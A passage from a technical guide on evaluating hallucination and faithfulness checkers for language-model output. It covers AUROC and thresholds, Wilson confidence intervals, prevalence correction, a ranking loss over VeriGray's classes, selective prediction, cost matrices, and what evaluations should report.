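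AUROC also covers all thresholds at once, while a working system uses one. Take two invented checkers:

- The first gives 60% of the unsupported claims a higher score than any supported claim, and scores the other 40% no differently from supported ones.
- The second gives 60% of the supported claims a lower score than any unsupported claim, and scores the other 40% no differently from unsupported ones.

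Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold that flags 5% of the supported claims, the first catches 62% of the unsupported claims and the second catches 12.5%. For a company that can tolerate few false alarms, these figures are more useful than the AUROC.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold tuned on one data set may fail on another because the scores shift. Sinha obtained thresholds of 0.474 on Natural Questions and 0.060 on HaluEval. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the Natural Questions threshold would catch only about 16% of HaluEval's unfaithful answers, and the HaluEval threshold would wrongly flag about 95% of the faithful answers in Natural Questions.

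*HalluScan* (2026) tuned a threshold in each of three domains and applied it to the others. Hallucination rates differed between domains by up to 37 times. On open-domain questions, F1 was 0.82 with a threshold tuned on either open-domain or scientific questions, but 0.41 with one tuned on the domain where errors were rare. In that domain, F1 was only 0.19 with its own threshold and 0.06 with either of the others. F1 also falls when errors become rarer, so only comparisons within one target domain show the effect of the threshold.

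A prompted judge may have no explicit threshold, but the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues tested four prompts on four models and found that wording alone could change a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The models behind an online service can also change. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the valid references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. A company should therefore set its threshold or prompt using labeled claims from its own documents and recheck it periodically.

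### How uncertain the contradiction figures are

The invented checker's accuracy rests on 1,000 claims, but its recall on contradictions rests on only 50. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion p measured on n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a checker catches 10 of 50 contradictions, its recall is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. If 10 of its 20 flags are correct, the interval for precision is wider, from 30% to 70%, whereas the interval for accuracy is only 86% to 90%. A second checker that caught 15 of the 50 contradictions might not be better. Measuring a recall of about 20% to within 5 points either way takes roughly 250 contradictions. If 5% of claims are contradictions, that means labeling about 5,000 claims.

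The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. For a checker that catches none of the 50 contradictions, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes/no data, after comparing several methods on simulated and real evaluations. These formulas all assume that the cases are independent, but several claims from one answer may share a misreading, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

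Uncertain recall also makes it hard to estimate how common contradictions are. The invented checker labels 2% of the claims contradicted, although the true share is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting such rates with the judge's measured error rates. Solving the earlier equation for x gives

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here TPR (recall) is 0.20, and FPR, the share of other claims that the checker labels contradicted, is 10/950. Suppose the checker labels 3% of a new system's claims contradicted. The corrected estimate is 10.3%, but if the true recall could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, the estimate ranges from 19% down to 6%. The correction removes the bias on average, provided the error rates carry over to the new system, but the estimate is still imprecise because recall was measured on only 50 contradictions.

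### A score that ranks the classes

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* introduces a metric that uses all seven of VeriGray's classes. It puts them in order of faithfulness, from lowest to highest: contradicting, fabricated, ambiguous, no-fact, out-dependent, implicitly supported, explicitly supported. The ranking loss then looks at every pair of sentences from different classes:

L = (1/|𝒫|) Σ ( 1[f(a) < f(b)] + ½ · 1[f(a) = f(b)] )

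𝒫 is the set of pairs (a, b) in which a has the more faithful label, and f is the checker's verdict, reduced to faithful or unfaithful. The loss for a pair is 1 if the checker puts the two sentences in the wrong order and ½ if it gives both the same verdict. Guessing gives a loss of 50% on average, and the best checker, DeepSeek-R1, has a loss of 34.4%.

Because f has only two values, no checker can reach zero loss. Even an error-free checker would give explicitly and implicitly supported sentences the same verdict. With VeriGray's class proportions, its loss would be about 18%, which makes DeepSeek-R1's result look less poor.

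The loss also gives little weight to rare classes. In the invented example, with the classes ordered contradicted, extrapolated, supported, the overall loss is about 20%. On the 7,500 pairs of an extrapolated and a contradicted claim, the loss is 70%, worse than guessing, because the checker accepts contradictions more often than extrapolations. But these pairs are fewer than 5% of the total.

If the order represents how well the passage supports a sentence, it is reasonable at the ends, because a contradicted sentence can't be true if the passage is, while a fabricated one might be. The middle is harder to defend, since a sentence like "would you like to learn more?" can't be more or less faithful to the passage.

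Whether an error is a contradiction or an extrapolation does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. A salary that contradicts the source may be off by 0.2%, while a fabricated court case can ruin a legal brief. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, divides contradictory claims into major ones, such as wrong numbers, and minor ones, such as imprecise wording. Masimov and colleagues consider fabricated attribution the most dangerous kind of error for a clinician, but it accounted for only 10.2% of the 59 errors they confirmed, compared with 42.4% for wrong numeric thresholds. An evaluation of harm should therefore rate each error's severity separately from its class.

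### Answering only when confident

Letting a checker accept only the claims it is most confident about and leaving the rest to a person, as in the test on VeriGray, is called selective prediction. Two figures describe the result:

- coverage = accepted claims / all claims
- selective risk = unsupported claims among those accepted / accepted claims

The invented checker accepts 820 claims, 60 of them unsupported, so its coverage is 82% and its risk is 7.3%. Suppose a stricter rule accepts only the 500 claims with the highest confidence, of which 490 are supported, 6 extrapolated and 4 contradicted. The risk falls to 2%, but people now have to read 500 claims instead of 180. Risk should also be broken down by class, because it would still be 2% if all 10 unsupported claims were contradictions. The breakdown matters because a claim that copies a sentence and changes one number may well receive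 high confidence.

How a test treats undecided cases can greatly change the score. Kim and colleagues' own program gave a verdict on 86% of the references. It caught 99.2% of the bad ones among those, but 82.0% overall if undecided references count as accepted, as they would if nobody checked them.

### When errors have different costs

A cost matrix assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. In this invented example, a simple false alarm has a penalty of 1, and accepting a contradicted claim has a penalty of m.

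| True class | Verdict: supported | Verdict: extrapolated | Verdict: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Extrapolated | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradicted | m | 1 | 0 |

The penalty for labeling a supported claim as contradicted is 2, because an editor may replace correct information. The penalty for confusing contradiction with extrapolation is only 1, because someone will still look at the claim.

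Now compare the first checker with a second one that finds more contradictions but raises more false alarms.

| True class | Verdict: supported | Verdict: extrapolated | Verdict: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 700 | 60 | 40 |
| Extrapolated | 20 | 105 | 25 |
| Contradicted | 8 | 7 | 35 |

The second checker has lower accuracy than the first (84.0% against 88.5%) but higher balanced accuracy (75.8% against 63.9%). Multiplying each error count by its penalty gives a total of 150 + 30m for the first checker and 232 + 8m for the second, where m is the penalty for a missed contradiction. If m is 3, the same as for a missed extrapolation, the first checker has the lower total, 240 against 256. If m is 10, as it might be for a leaflet on drug doses, the second has a much lower total, 312 against 450. The second checker becomes preferable when m exceeds about 3.7.

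Costs can also decide the verdict on a single claim. According to the rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, a classifier should choose the class with the lowest expected cost:

cost(i) = Σⱼ P(j) · C(i, j)

P(j) is the probability that the true class is j, and C(i, j) is the penalty for giving verdict i when the true class is j. Suppose a claim is supported with probability 0.80, extrapolated with probability 0.05 and contradicted with probability 0.15, and m is 10. The expected penalty is 1.65 for "supported", 0.95 for "extrapolated" and 1.65 for "contradicted", so "extrapolated" has the lowest expected penalty even though it is the least likely class. That verdict makes sense as an instruction to check the claim again, but a reader would take it as a finding about the passage. A system that uses penalties this way should keep the action separate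 from the label, and it needs probabilities that match how often each class occurs.

### What an evaluation should report

The full confusion matrix is the most useful thing to publish because readers can use it to calculate any metric that doesn't require varying the decision threshold, and can weight each type of error themselves. Its rows and columns need clear labels. Galimzianova and colleagues printed a matrix with the two axis labels swapped, as their precision and recall figures show. With the labels corrected, the matrix shows that their classifier accepted 17 of the 137 contradicted claims as supported.

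Evaluations should report recall for each class alongside any overall score. They should also report each class's share of the examples and whether those shares come from natural answers or from how the test was built. Readers whose documents produce a different mix of classes can then reweight the per-class results to match, as long as the error rates within each class stay similar. Precision alone can't be adjusted this way.

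Each figure needs an interval, including a separate one for contradictions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which kind of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of test cases or differences between repeated runs of the judge. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, also recommends reporting how the threshold was set and how verdicts were combined. Reports should also include the formula for each summary score. Opitz examined 42 overviews of language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula and about three quarters gave no real reason for their choice of metric.

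The labeling rule belongs in the report too, because it determines what counts as a mistake. Demir and Canbaz examined 27 claims that at least six of their seven models got wrong. One claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision only cited the section of the traffic law that covers this offense. Under their rule, the claim is "not found", but it would be supported under a rule that allows general legal knowledge. Publishing the individual verdicts along with the rule would let others rescore the checkers under a different rule.
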